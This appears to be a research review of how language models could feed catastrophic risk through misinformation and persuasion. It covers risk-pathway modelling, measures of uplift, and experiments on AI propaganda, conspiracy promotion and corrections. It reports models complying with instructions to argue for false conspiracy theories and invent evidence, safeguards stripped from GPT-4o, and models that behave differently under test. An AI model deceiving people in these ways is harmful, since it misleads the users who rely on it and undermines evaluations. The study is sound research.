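# Misinformation, persuasion and hacking with language models as routes to catastrophe

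## What a route to catastrophe is and how a model's contribution is measured

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Its developer trains it in two stages. During pre-training, the program processes a huge amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts its internal settings (the "weights") whenever it makes a mistake. During post-training, the developer refines those weights so that the program follows instructions, declines some requests and does better at particular jobs, such as mathematics or programming. Developers don't write the resulting abilities in by hand, and they often cannot predict which ones will appear. ChatGPT, the chat product of the American company OpenAI, had 700 million weekly users by 2025, up from 200 million a year earlier, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report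 reviews scientific evidence published before December 2025, with guidance from more than 100 experts, some nominated by over 30 countries and international bodies.

A language model that writes fluently can write convincing falsehoods. It can also persuade people, which means changing what they believe or do through communication, whether the content is true or false. If it can write software, it can help its user break into other people's computers. These abilities don't kill anyone by themselves, and whether they could contribute to deaths on a large scale depends on what people do with them, what else those people need, and how much they could have done without the model.

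How much a person has to do depends partly on how the developer has set up the model. An assistant answers a person, who then does the work. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a store of notes, that carries out a task over many steps with little human direction. The software around the model, called scaffolding, lets it plan, act, look at the result and act again. Someone who wants support for a petition can ask an assistant for a good letter and then send it. An agent could look up the addresses, write to each person separately and deal with the replies. A study of what people achieve with an assistant therefore does not measure what an agent would achieve with almost no human involvement.

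### What counts as catastrophic

The word "catastrophic" has no single meaning in this field. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) defines it as harm that is both grave and far-reaching, such as "several million fatalities" or a serious breakdown of the world's social and political order. The paper's historical precedent for a biological attack, the anthrax letters mailed in the United States in 2001, killed five people and infected 17 others. That was one of the worst biological attacks in history, but several million deaths would be several hundred thousand times as many. The social and political part of the definition is looser because it doesn't require any particular number of deaths.

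Companies define the relevant harms in other terms. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025, a document in which a developer describes how it will manage risks as its models improve. Most frameworks rest on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or restrict a model. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model counted as "High" if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and as "Critical" if it could introduce unprecedented new ones. If a model was "Critical", the company would halt further development until its safeguards met a stricter standard. Amazon wrote of "significant harm to the public", and xAI of heightened safeguards for scenarios such as large-scale violence or terrorism. The European Union's AI Act applies its own term, "systemic risk", to general-purpose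 models that pose risks of "large-scale harm". "Severe", "significant" and "large-scale" are not interchangeable, and none of them can be assumed to mean Chin's millions, so the meaning of a threshold depends on who set it.

Reaching a capability threshold does not always mean that tests found a dangerous ability. Several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices who wanted to make weapons. OpenAI described its step as precautionary and acknowledged that it lacked definitive evidence of such help. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) object that these thresholds never measure risk. A company that only checks whether a model has a given ability cannot know how much its safeguards reduce the danger, or whether they are enough.

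### From an ability to a harm

A pathway is the chain of steps from a model's ability, through someone's use of it, to harm, and measuring risk means following that chain to its end. Chin describes each pathway with three terms from safety engineering. The hazard is a potential source of harm, the event is a change in circumstances, and the consequence is the outcome of that event. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the hazard is a model with relevant abilities, the event is the release of a poison or germ, and the consequence is mass injury and death. For computer attacks, the hazard is a model with offensive abilities and the event is an attack. Chin calls this pathway less direct because the consequence depends on the target, and could be damage to critical infrastructure, a broken supply chain or a worse conflict between states.

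Chin treats the model as the hazard, even though the malice lies with the user, because the model's abilities are dual-use. Knowledge of biology serves medical research, and skill at finding software flaws helps the people who repair them, so these abilities are only potential sources of harm. Chin grants that the choice is somewhat subjective. The paper has no pathway for persuasion, but one can be built on the same pattern. The hazard is a model that makes false claims convincing, the event is that many people act on such a claim, and the consequence is the deaths that follow from what they did or failed to do. This pathway will be hard to trace because it runs through the decisions of many people, each of whom may have other reasons for deciding as they do.

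Listing the steps shows where a chain could break. Comparing one chain with another takes numbers, and Murray and colleagues supply a structure for them, which they apply in nine models of cyber risk. In its simplest form it is a product:

**expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success**

Murray and colleagues measure damage in money, though deaths would work equally well, and they use ranges where the formula has single values. A model can raise any of the four factors. It may enable attacks by people who would otherwise have lacked the skill, or let each attacker try more often. They call a rise in the number of attacks "volume uplift". A model may also raise the chance that an attempt works ("efficacy uplift"), or raise the damage by putting larger, more valuable and better defended victims within reach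 ("target uplift"). Doubling any one factor doubles the expected harm, so a tool that only increases the number of clumsy attacks can add as much expected harm as one that makes a few attacks much more effective.

The average doesn't distinguish the risk of a catastrophe from frequent small harms, though. A thousand attacks a year that kill one person each have an expected harm of 1,000 deaths a year, and so does a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an attack that kills a million. Only the attack that kills a million would be a catastrophe, and a model could make the small attacks much worse without changing the risk of the large one.

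A model can make one step of a plot certain to succeed and still leave the whole plot likely to fail. Suppose a plot has five necessary, independent steps, and the plotters have a 50% chance at each. Their chance of completing all five is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 3%. If a model makes one step certain, four uncertain steps remain, and the chance doubles to about 6%.

People who doubt that models matter much for weapons or attacks often have a calculation like this in mind. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on the numbers. If one of the five steps had a 1% chance of success and the others 50%, making that step certain would multiply the overall chance by a hundred, from about 0.06% to 6%. Modest help with every step can also matter more than perfect help with one. Raising all five from 50% to 60% takes the overall chance from 3% to nearly 8%. The weakest assumption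 is that the steps are independent, because groups tend to be good at most steps or bad at most of them. If half of all groups could do everything and the other half nothing, each step would still have a 50% success rate, but half of the plots would succeed. A step also stops being necessary if someone finds a way around it.

### Uplift, and the comparison that decides it

Uplift is how much better a person does with a model than with the tools they would otherwise have. To measure it, a researcher needs a baseline, meaning what people could do, or what harm occurred, without the model. The same model's measured uplift varies with the baseline chosen.

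In another invented case, 20 of 100 people succeed at a planning task using internet search. With last year's model 28 succeed, with this year's model 30, and with a human expert's help 60. This year's model therefore gives an uplift of ten percentage points over search and two over last year's model, but falls 30 points short of the expert. Someone could accurately quote the first figure to argue that the model is dangerous, or either of the others to argue that it is harmless.

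An experiment on political propaganda with 8,221 participants, one of the persuasion studies that Bengio and colleagues tabulate, shows the same thing. Compared with no propaganda, text from a model moved people's agreement by 21.2 percentage points, while real covert propaganda by human authors moved it by 23. The model had a large effect, but it was no more persuasive than the propagandists it might replace. It might well be cheaper, but the experiment did not set out to measure cost.

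The right baseline depends on the decision. Internet search suits the question of whether a model helps novices. An expert is a better comparison for a state or well-funded group that already employs experts, and such users may gain speed more than ability. For a company about to release a slightly better model, the natural comparison is with what the public can already use, and the difference is called marginal risk. But Bengio and colleagues point out that small increases in risk can add up to a large one over successive releases, even if each looked acceptable at the time. In the invented case, ten releases that each add two points would double the success rate achieved with internet search. Murray and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing their baseline at attackers who make little or no use of AI.

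### What each kind of evidence can show

Five main kinds of evidence bear on a model's contribution, and they differ greatly in strength. Controlled trials are the best evidence of whether a model makes a difference at all, and recorded harm is the best evidence of whether anyone has been harmed. Company reports of misuse rank below both, followed by expert judgement of a plan and then benchmark scores. The ranking depends on how much of the route to catastrophe each kind of evidence covers and whether it includes a comparison.

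A benchmark is a standard set of tasks on which researchers score a model. It measures only the hazard, not the later stages of a route to catastrophe. Even for the hazard, the score can be too high if the test questions were in the training data, or too low if the testers failed to draw out what the model can do or the model made a mistake that a human partner would have quickly corrected. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently in the two.

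In expert judgement, specialists read a plan and estimate whether it would work. They assess the whole plan, whereas a benchmark tests isolated questions, but nobody carries the plan out, so they have to fill in the rest of the pathway from their own knowledge. They also do not always agree. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would change one type of attack. The experts' estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amount of damage, which are three of the four factors in the formula, varied far more than their estimates of the chance of success.

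In a controlled trial, researchers give some participants a model and others only the baseline tools, then compare their performance. If the researchers assign the model at random and the groups are large enough, a difference between the groups is hard to explain by anything other than the model. This is the proper way to measure uplift, and the trials of weapons planning use it. Bengio and colleagues note that earlier trials had small samples and perhaps unrepresentative participants, and that they went out of date quickly as models improved. Laws and treaties also prevent researchers from testing the real task, so they often study harmless substitutes and have to argue that the results apply to the real task.

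Company reports of misuse describe what real people used a model for, which no laboratory study can do. But the cases are selected, because a developer sees only what happens on its own service, detects only some of the misuse there, and chooses which cases to publish. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights are public, can run it offline where no company can monitor its use. The reports can therefore show that a kind of misuse has happened but not how often, and they seldom compare the result with what the same attacker would have managed without the model.

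Only records of actual harm measure the consequences themselves, but it is hard to tell from them how much AI contributed. Bengio and colleagues observe that a rise in computer attacks may reflect help from AI but also better detection, and that victims of fraud often don't report it out of embarrassment. A clean record offers some reassurance about common harms but very little about catastrophes, because very rare events can be many years apart. If the yearly chance of a disaster were 1%, there would still be about a 90% chance of ten years without one.

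Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that, in experiments, text from models can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing, while manipulation in the real world was documented but not yet widespread. They found strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using AI in cyberattacks, but could not tell whether this had increased the overall scale and severity of attacks. They also concluded that models can provide detailed information relevant to biological weapons, but that it remained hard to assess how much the need for equipment, materials and practical skill still holds back people who would use that information.

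## How well models make people believe false claims

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but released only a much smaller version of it. The full model, trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) attributes the decision to concern about malicious uses, including mass-produced fake news. Over nine months OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes, smallest first, while its staff and outside partners studied possible harms. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes the debate this caused and notes that some researchers still recommend releasing models in stages.

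OpenAI was guessing at how readers would react. Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani later tested this with GPT-3, the next model in the series, in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans* (2023). They asked 697 people to judge tweets about vaccines, climate change, 5G and similar subjects, some written by real Twitter users and some by GPT-3. People identified 92% of the false human tweets as false, and 89% of GPT-3's. The difference is real but small, at three extra mistakes per hundred false tweets. GPT-3 had a larger advantage with accurate tweets, as people recognised 84% of its accurate tweets as accurate, against 72% of the human ones. The participants also knew they were being tested on spotting falsehoods, which probably made them more suspicious than they would be when reading tweets on their phones.

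*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024), the propaganda experiment in Bengio and colleagues' table, measured agreement instead. The researchers took six articles from covert campaigns with likely links to Iran or Russia and had GPT-3 write new articles on the same themes. They surveyed Americans in December 2021, and 24.4% agreed with claims such as that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US-Mexico border wall without having read an article. Agreement was 43.5% after a GPT-3 article and 47.4% after the original propaganda. Excluding two of GPT-3's 18 articles, which never made the intended point, raised its figure to 45.6%, and this gives the 21.2-point effect in the table. With better instructions, and only the best of three articles on each topic, agreement reached 52.7%. That last figure overstates the model's persuasiveness, because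 the researchers picked the best articles by their results in the same survey, and a propagandist would have to choose in advance. The effects are probably large partly because few readers had a prior opinion about Saudi funding for the wall.

Later studies went beyond surveys and fixed texts. *Generative propaganda* examined a real state-backed propaganda site and found that it produced more articles, on more topics, after it adopted AI tools. The bigger change was that models became able to hold a conversation and respond to a person's own reasons for believing something. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) used such conversations to weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories, and the effect lasted. This went against the common view that believers ignore evidence because they want to believe. According to MIT Sloan,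 the researchers warned that the same technology could talk people into such theories.

### Arguing for and against a conspiracy theory

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested that warning in four experiments with 3,996 Americans (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026). Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75. They then told a model to argue that the theory was true or that it was false, choosing at random. The participant chatted with the model, typically for five to ten minutes, and rated the theory again. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant arguing for a falsehood.

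Choosing people in the middle of the belief scale made the comparison fair, because committed believers differ from committed sceptics in many ways. If the model had tried to convert each of those groups to the other side, it would have been impossible to tell whether a difference in results came from the direction of the argument or the kind of person. The study had no control group, but earlier studies had found almost no change in the beliefs of people who chatted with a model about something unrelated.

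The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from which the research organisation FAR.AI had removed nearly all the safeguards. The second used standard GPT-4o, and the third used the same standard model with an instruction to be accurate. The fourth divided 1,272 people among four newer models with their normal safeguards. The instructions explicitly allowed the model to invent evidence in every experiment except the third. The table leaves out one of the four newer models, GPT-5.2, because it mostly did not follow its instructions.

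| Model | Change in belief when told to argue for the theory | Change when told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The model was not consistently more persuasive when it argued for the truth. In the first two experiments, its effects on people were about as large when it argued for the theory as when it argued against it, too close to tell apart. Among the newer models, Claude moved people further towards the theory than away from it, and Gemini did the reverse. With its ordinary safeguards, GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, the same rate as the version without safeguards. The newer models had larger effects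 than GPT-4o, but this may not be due to better arguments. They also wrote about twice as much text per conversation, and their participants were younger on average than those in the first two experiments.

Large shifts in belief were more often toward the truth, which the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The average participant started at 55, so there was room for a shift of that size in either direction. Arguing for a theory mostly made it somewhat more plausible to many people, while arguing against it persuaded fewer people but led more of them to give the theory up almost entirely.

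People in the first two experiments didn't seem to sense that a model was misleading them. They rated its arguments as stronger and more informative than those of the model that argued against the theory, and found it less adversarial. This may be partly because they had chosen theories that they half believed, and the misleading model agreed with them. But when Costello and colleagues pooled the conversations from all four experiments, keeping only those in which the model followed its instructions, they reported higher ratings for the model that argued against the theory.

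People also differed a great deal in how much their beliefs changed. Those who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. Age and political views made no reliable difference.

### Accuracy, refusal and correction

In the third experiment, the researchers no longer let GPT-4o invent evidence and told it to always use accurate and truthful arguments. The share of false claims in its case for the theory fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, according to an automated fact-checker, and its effect on belief fell by roughly two-thirds. Its effect when it argued against the theory hardly changed. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory. In many of these it presented the facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. But even when the model did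 try to promote the theory, it was only 64% as effective as the standard model. The researchers did not preregister this experiment and call its results exploratory, although only the instruction differed from the second experiment.

A model instructed to be accurate can still mislead people with true statements, for example by listing real occasions on which a government lied and leaving the reader to conclude that it is lying now. Costello and colleagues found that belief still rose in the most accurate quarter of the conversations in which the model argued for the theory. The increases were 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the first three experiments, close to the averages for all conversations. A fact-checker who checked each claim separately would find little wrong with such a conversation.

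Making a higher share of false claims did not clearly make a model more persuasive. In the fourth experiment, 88.6% of Gemini's claims in favour of the theory were false, compared with 40.7% of Claude's, yet Claude shifted people's beliefs more. With only a few models to compare, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that invented evidence matters less in this kind of persuasion than one might expect.

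Unlike the other newer models, GPT-5.2 promoted the theory in only 21.4% of the conversations in which it was told to. It openly declined in 15.6% and argued against the theory in 62.5%. On average, people who talked to it under those instructions ended up 14 points less convinced. A capable model can therefore resist being used this way, but one model's resistance has a limited effect on the overall risk, because someone who wants to spread a falsehood can pick a different model. Claude, Gemini and Grok complied in 88% to 97% of conversations. Anyone able to strip the safeguards from a model, as FAR.AI did, would not need the developer's cooperation.

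After the second rating, everyone who had heard GPT-4o argue for a theory learned that it might have deceived them, then talked to a new copy that rebutted the first copy's false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to nearly six points below its starting level. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o argued for the theory, then fell to 10% after the correction.

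False beliefs from a model are therefore not especially hard to remove, at least when corrected within minutes. But conditions were about as favourable as possible, because the correction came immediately, an authority had just admitted the deception, and the correcting model had the full transcript and knew exactly which claims to rebut. People who encounter false claims in ordinary life seldom have any of these advantages. The correction was ethically necessary, but it means the experiments cannot show how long the false beliefs would have lasted without it.

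### What people would pass on

A false belief spreads further if the people who hold it repeat it. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it. The researchers counted a post as shared if its writer put that likelihood above 50 out of 100.

After people heard the case against a theory, the share who would publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish a post opposing it rose by 22.2. The case in favour had much weaker effects. The share who would publish a supporting post rose by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, both just short of statistical significance, and did not clearly change with Gemini. In conversations where the model complied, arguing against a theory shifted posts about three times as much as arguing for it.

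Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. If that holds outside the experiment, relatively few people would pass on a falsehood spread by a model, so the model would have to reach most of its targets itself. But the posts were never published. The result also doesn't show how people make private decisions, such as whether to follow medical advice, where nobody's reputation is at stake.

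### Warnings and corrections that a model writes

A model can also write text meant to counter false claims. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, tested "prebunking", which means showing people a weakened form of a false claim, along with facts that rebut it, before they see the full version. They recruited 4,293 registered US voters in August 2024 and assigned each to one of five rumours about election fraud. Some voters read a short warning that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, wrote using information from the federal agency responsible for election security. The others read an article about remote work. Everyone then read a piece promoting the rumour, which the researchers had adapted from the partisan news site Breitbart.

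Average belief in the rumour rose from 4.89 to 5.32 on a scale from 0 to 10 among voters who got no warning, and fell from 4.85 to 4.78 among those who got one. The warnings had the largest effect on the articles that were most persuasive without them. An article about errors in the voter rolls raised belief by a full point in people without a warning and by only 0.05 in people with one. The article about late changes in the vote count did not raise belief even without a warning, so there was no increase to prevent.

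For the published version of the study, WashU, Sinclair's university in St. Louis, reports an overall effect of 0.55 points straight after reading and 0.17 a week later, or about a third of the original effect. The effect is a difference between two groups, so it could have shrunk because the warning wore off or because the Breitbart article wore off in people who read it without a warning. The warnings also raised confidence in the national vote count by about 0.19 points, but that gain was no longer detectable a week later.

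The main attraction is speed. Human experts refined the instructions using one rumour, and Claude then wrote the warnings for the others, which went out unedited. Linegar and colleagues found no sign that these were less effective than the one people had reviewed. The warnings may also work without a conversation. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) describe a second experiment, with 5,432 voters in the weeks around the 2024 election. Some voters got a chatbot and others got an article with the same content. The two reduced belief in rumours by similar amounts, and some of the reduction lasted past the election. But only a tenth of the voters got the article, so the experiment could have missed a small difference.

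General warnings about AI are less effective. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* tested several defences against a misleading article written by a model. The science news service Scimex reports that the article influenced people whether or not they knew that AI had written it, and that a disclaimer made no difference. Material that lowered people's trust in AI did not protect them either, but rebutting the article afterwards helped. People seem to need an answer to the particular claim, which is a problem when the claim is new and the facts are not yet known.

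In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran one experiment within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and another within days of the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The 1,514 adults in the analysis all held conspiratorial views about one of the two events. A conversation with a Google model that argued against those views lowered belief by about seven points out of 100, compared with a conversation about cats and dogs. A fact sheet with 15 sourced items lowered it by only about one point. After the attack on Trump, when investigators knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives, the model relied less on facts and more on urging people not to jump to conclusions.

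The later effects were inconsistent. Two months later, people who had discussed the first attempt on Trump's life with the model had about half the odds of believing that the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden. The follow-up to the Kirk experiment found no effect on beliefs about a mass shooting at a church. Belief in other conspiracy theories fell slightly, but the drop was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for which participants had returned for the follow-up.

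In 34 conversations, the model wrongly told people that Kirk had not been murdered. The errors were too few to affect the results, but they show a weakness in using a model to correct rumours about recent events. A model can sound as confident when spreading a falsehood as when correcting one, and it would presumably argue just as readily against a conspiracy that turned out to be real.

### Volunteers, attention and competing sources

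The people in these experiments had signed up to answer surveys, and nearly all the recent results come from Americans. The researchers also removed people who failed attention checks, which is sensible for measuring how a message affects someone who reads it. But most people who come across a false claim online don't have to read it, let alone discuss it for several minutes, so a 13-point effect on people who talk to a model could be negligible across a population in which hardly anyone does. Even volunteers sometimes quit. In the experiment about the attempt on Trump's life, 32 people quit during or after the conversation that challenged their beliefs and only three quit the one about pets, although the first group was only about twice as large.

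These studies also measured outcomes as answers on a scale. None of them followed participants to see whether they voted differently, refused a treatment or hurt anyone, and a person can move from 50 to 65 on a slider without changing their behavior. On the pathway from a model's ability to a harm, the experiments establish the hazard and only the very beginning of the event.

Almost every participant also heard from one source at a time. Outside a survey, a person who hears a conspiracy theory from a chatbot may also hear about it from a spouse, a doctor, a news programme or another chatbot. The experiments came closest to a contest between the two sides when participants heard one after the other. In the conspiracy experiments, the correction came last and more than cancelled the falsehood's effect. In the election experiment, the falsehood came last, but the earlier warning still blocked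 most of its effect. Both results favour the truth, but the side promoting the falsehood could not reply in either case.

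## Why conversation with a model changes minds

Unlike an article, a model can answer objections, use what the other person has just said, and bring up a new fact when an earlier one fails to persuade. The conspiracy experiments measured the combined effect of these abilities. To learn which matters most, researchers have to vary one at a time, which takes a very large number of conversations.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues), published in *Science* in December 2025, reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 political issues, and produced more than 91,000 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked for two to ten turns with a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations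 lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion as the gap between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

In one study, a 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved people's views by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by 3.6 points more. The short message therefore had about two-thirds of the conversation's effect. People in the conversation presumably read far more than 200 words, so the extra 3.6 points may be due as much to the amount of text as to the exchange itself.

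### Size, tuning, instructions and personal data

Hackenburg and colleagues tested the effect of size by giving open-weight models of very different sizes the same basic training in conversation. The persuasive effect rose by about 1.8 points for every tenfold increase in pre-training computation. Commercial models, which their developers refine in different and undisclosed ways, followed no reliable trend. OpenAI's changes between the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, which are probably the same size, made a difference of 3.5 points in a direct comparison. The researchers estimate that using a hundred times as much computation as the largest current models would add only 3.2 points.

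The researchers then tuned models for persuasion in two ways. Training a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no clear difference. The other method used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift a person's opinion. At every turn the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest. This added 2.3 points to the effect of two open-weight models, which had averaged 7.3 points. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much.

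Tuning increased persuasiveness by as much as 51%. It raised Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 8B is one of the smaller open-weight models, some of which can run on a laptop, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with few resources could build persuasive systems that no developer controls. Their experiment supports only part of that warning, because the model that chose the replies was a version of GPT-4o trained on tens of thousands of conversations in which the change of opinion had been measured. Someone working alone would have to find substitutes for both that model and those conversations.

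For the third lever, the researchers gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. The most basic was only to be as persuasive as possible, and it moved people by 8.34 points on a 100-point scale. An instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.60 points. The study's summary reports this 2.26-point gain as 27%, which is its size relative to the original 8.34 points. It does not mean that opinion moved by 27 points or that 27% of people changed their minds. The 51% from tuning is also a relative gain, on a similarly small base.

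The instruction about facts worked better than any of the others. Two of the others did worse than the basic instruction. One told the model to frame its argument in terms of the person's moral values, and the other told it to use "deep canvassing", a method of patient, sympathetic questioning that some campaigners use when they go door to door.

Personal data made the least difference, although many people had feared it most. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods: giving the model the participant's first rating and the reasons for it, training models on data that included people's age, gender and politics, and giving the same data to the reward model. The effect was 8.5 points without personal data. Adding it raised the effect by 0.43 points on average, and by no more than one point with any method. This means that a profile adds little once the conversation has begun. Adapting to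 someone may still help, because a model without a profile can respond to what the person writes.

### More claims, and more false ones

Most of the changes that made the models more persuasive also made them state more factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues measured information density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation, using GPT-4o, whose counts agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. The instruction to use facts produced the most claims, and tuning with the reward model also increased the number. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. Across all the conditions in the three experiments, differences in information density accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasive effect.

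A model with web search then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings again agreed well with those of human fact-checkers. It judged 81% of the claims to be more accurate than not, but the most persuasive set-ups were usually among the less accurate. When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. At those rates, a conversation with 25 claims contains about 15 accurate claims and ten inaccurate ones, while a conversation with ten claims contains about eight accurate claims and two inaccurate ones.

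Lower accuracy could have been a cause of the greater persuasion or a side effect of it. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling one large Llama model to make up information. It made slightly more false claims than the same model given the ordinary instruction to use facts, but it was no more persuasive. Across the whole study, more false claims were not associated with more persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. The most likely explanation is that a model pushed to produce many facts runs short of accurate ones, and that people are persuaded by the number of claims whether or not they are true.

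In the conspiracy experiments, by contrast, GPT-4o became much less persuasive when it had to be accurate. The difference is probably due to the subject, since many true points support each side of a dispute about housing or taxes, but very few support a false theory.

The researchers also estimated that combining the best model, instructions, tuning and personal data would have an effect of 15.9 points on average and 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. About 30% of the claims in such conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average one. A developer who tuned a model only for persuasion, with no intent to deceive, could still spread a good deal of misinformation.

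### Choosing between candidates

Many people have never thought much about policy questions, so their views on them are easy to change. A preference between two well-known politicians should be harder to change. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested this before the American presidential election of 2024 and the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025. They randomly assigned people to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates, and instructed it to be polite, rely on facts and acknowledge the other person's views. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them.

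The American experiment had 2,306 participants, according to Scimex. The chatbot slightly strengthened the views of people who already favoured its candidate and had a larger effect on people who opposed that candidate. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale after about six minutes with the chatbot that supported her. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the average shift of a couple of points was "not a huge effect", though substantially bigger than the effect of traditional campaign advertising.

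The effects were larger among about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, at up to ten points according to the technology site NoypiGeeks. One plausible reason they were smaller in the United States is that Americans had been hearing about Trump for nearly a decade and had little left to learn. If models persuade mainly by supplying facts, they should have the least effect on the best-informed people.

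Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, point out that the chatbots in these experiments were less accurate when they argued for right-wing positions, even though they were instructed to stick to the truth. A campaign that used such a chatbot could therefore mislead voters without knowing it.

### Models against people

A large effect matters less if a human volunteer could have produced the same one. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined the seven studies they could find that compared models with people directly, with 17,422 participants in all. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour, which is too small to tell apart from zero. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. If it were 25 points on a 100-point scale, the difference would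 be half a point.)

The seven results varied much more than chance would explain. In one, the propaganda experiment by Goldstein and colleagues, GPT-3 did slightly worse than the human propagandists. In another, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than paid people at steering others towards particular answers in a quiz. An average of such different comparisons is weak evidence of what a current model can do in conversation.

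*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, with four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Three of the experiments concerned ten British policy questions, and participants were not told whether they were typing to a person or a model. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all were instructed to provide information, the instruction that had worked best in the earlier study. The control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

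The researchers looked for skilled human persuaders to compare with the AI. They held a four-round tournament in which 1,154 members of the public tried to persuade strangers, and invited roughly the best tenth. They recruited 56 elite debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and four of whom had been world champions. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The top four persuaders in each group won prizes of between £250 and £1,000. Debaters and tournament winners also earned a bonus for each conversation, which grew as their results came closer to the AI's. The debaters chose the policy positions that everyone argued for.

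| Persuaders | Number of people | Preparation | Effect on opinion, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | About 16 hours of paid research in total, plus practice against the AI | 9.7 |
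| AI models | – | – | About 13 |

Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. The researchers also estimated each persuader's ability separately, and the highest human estimate, for one of the coached debaters, was four points below the AI's.

In two four-hour coaching sessions, debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how far each of their own past conversations had moved the other person. They could also stop at any point in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written instead. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their results improved by only about one point, which could have been due to chance. The gap between debaters and AI, measured within each experiment, narrowed from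 6.0 points to 4.1.

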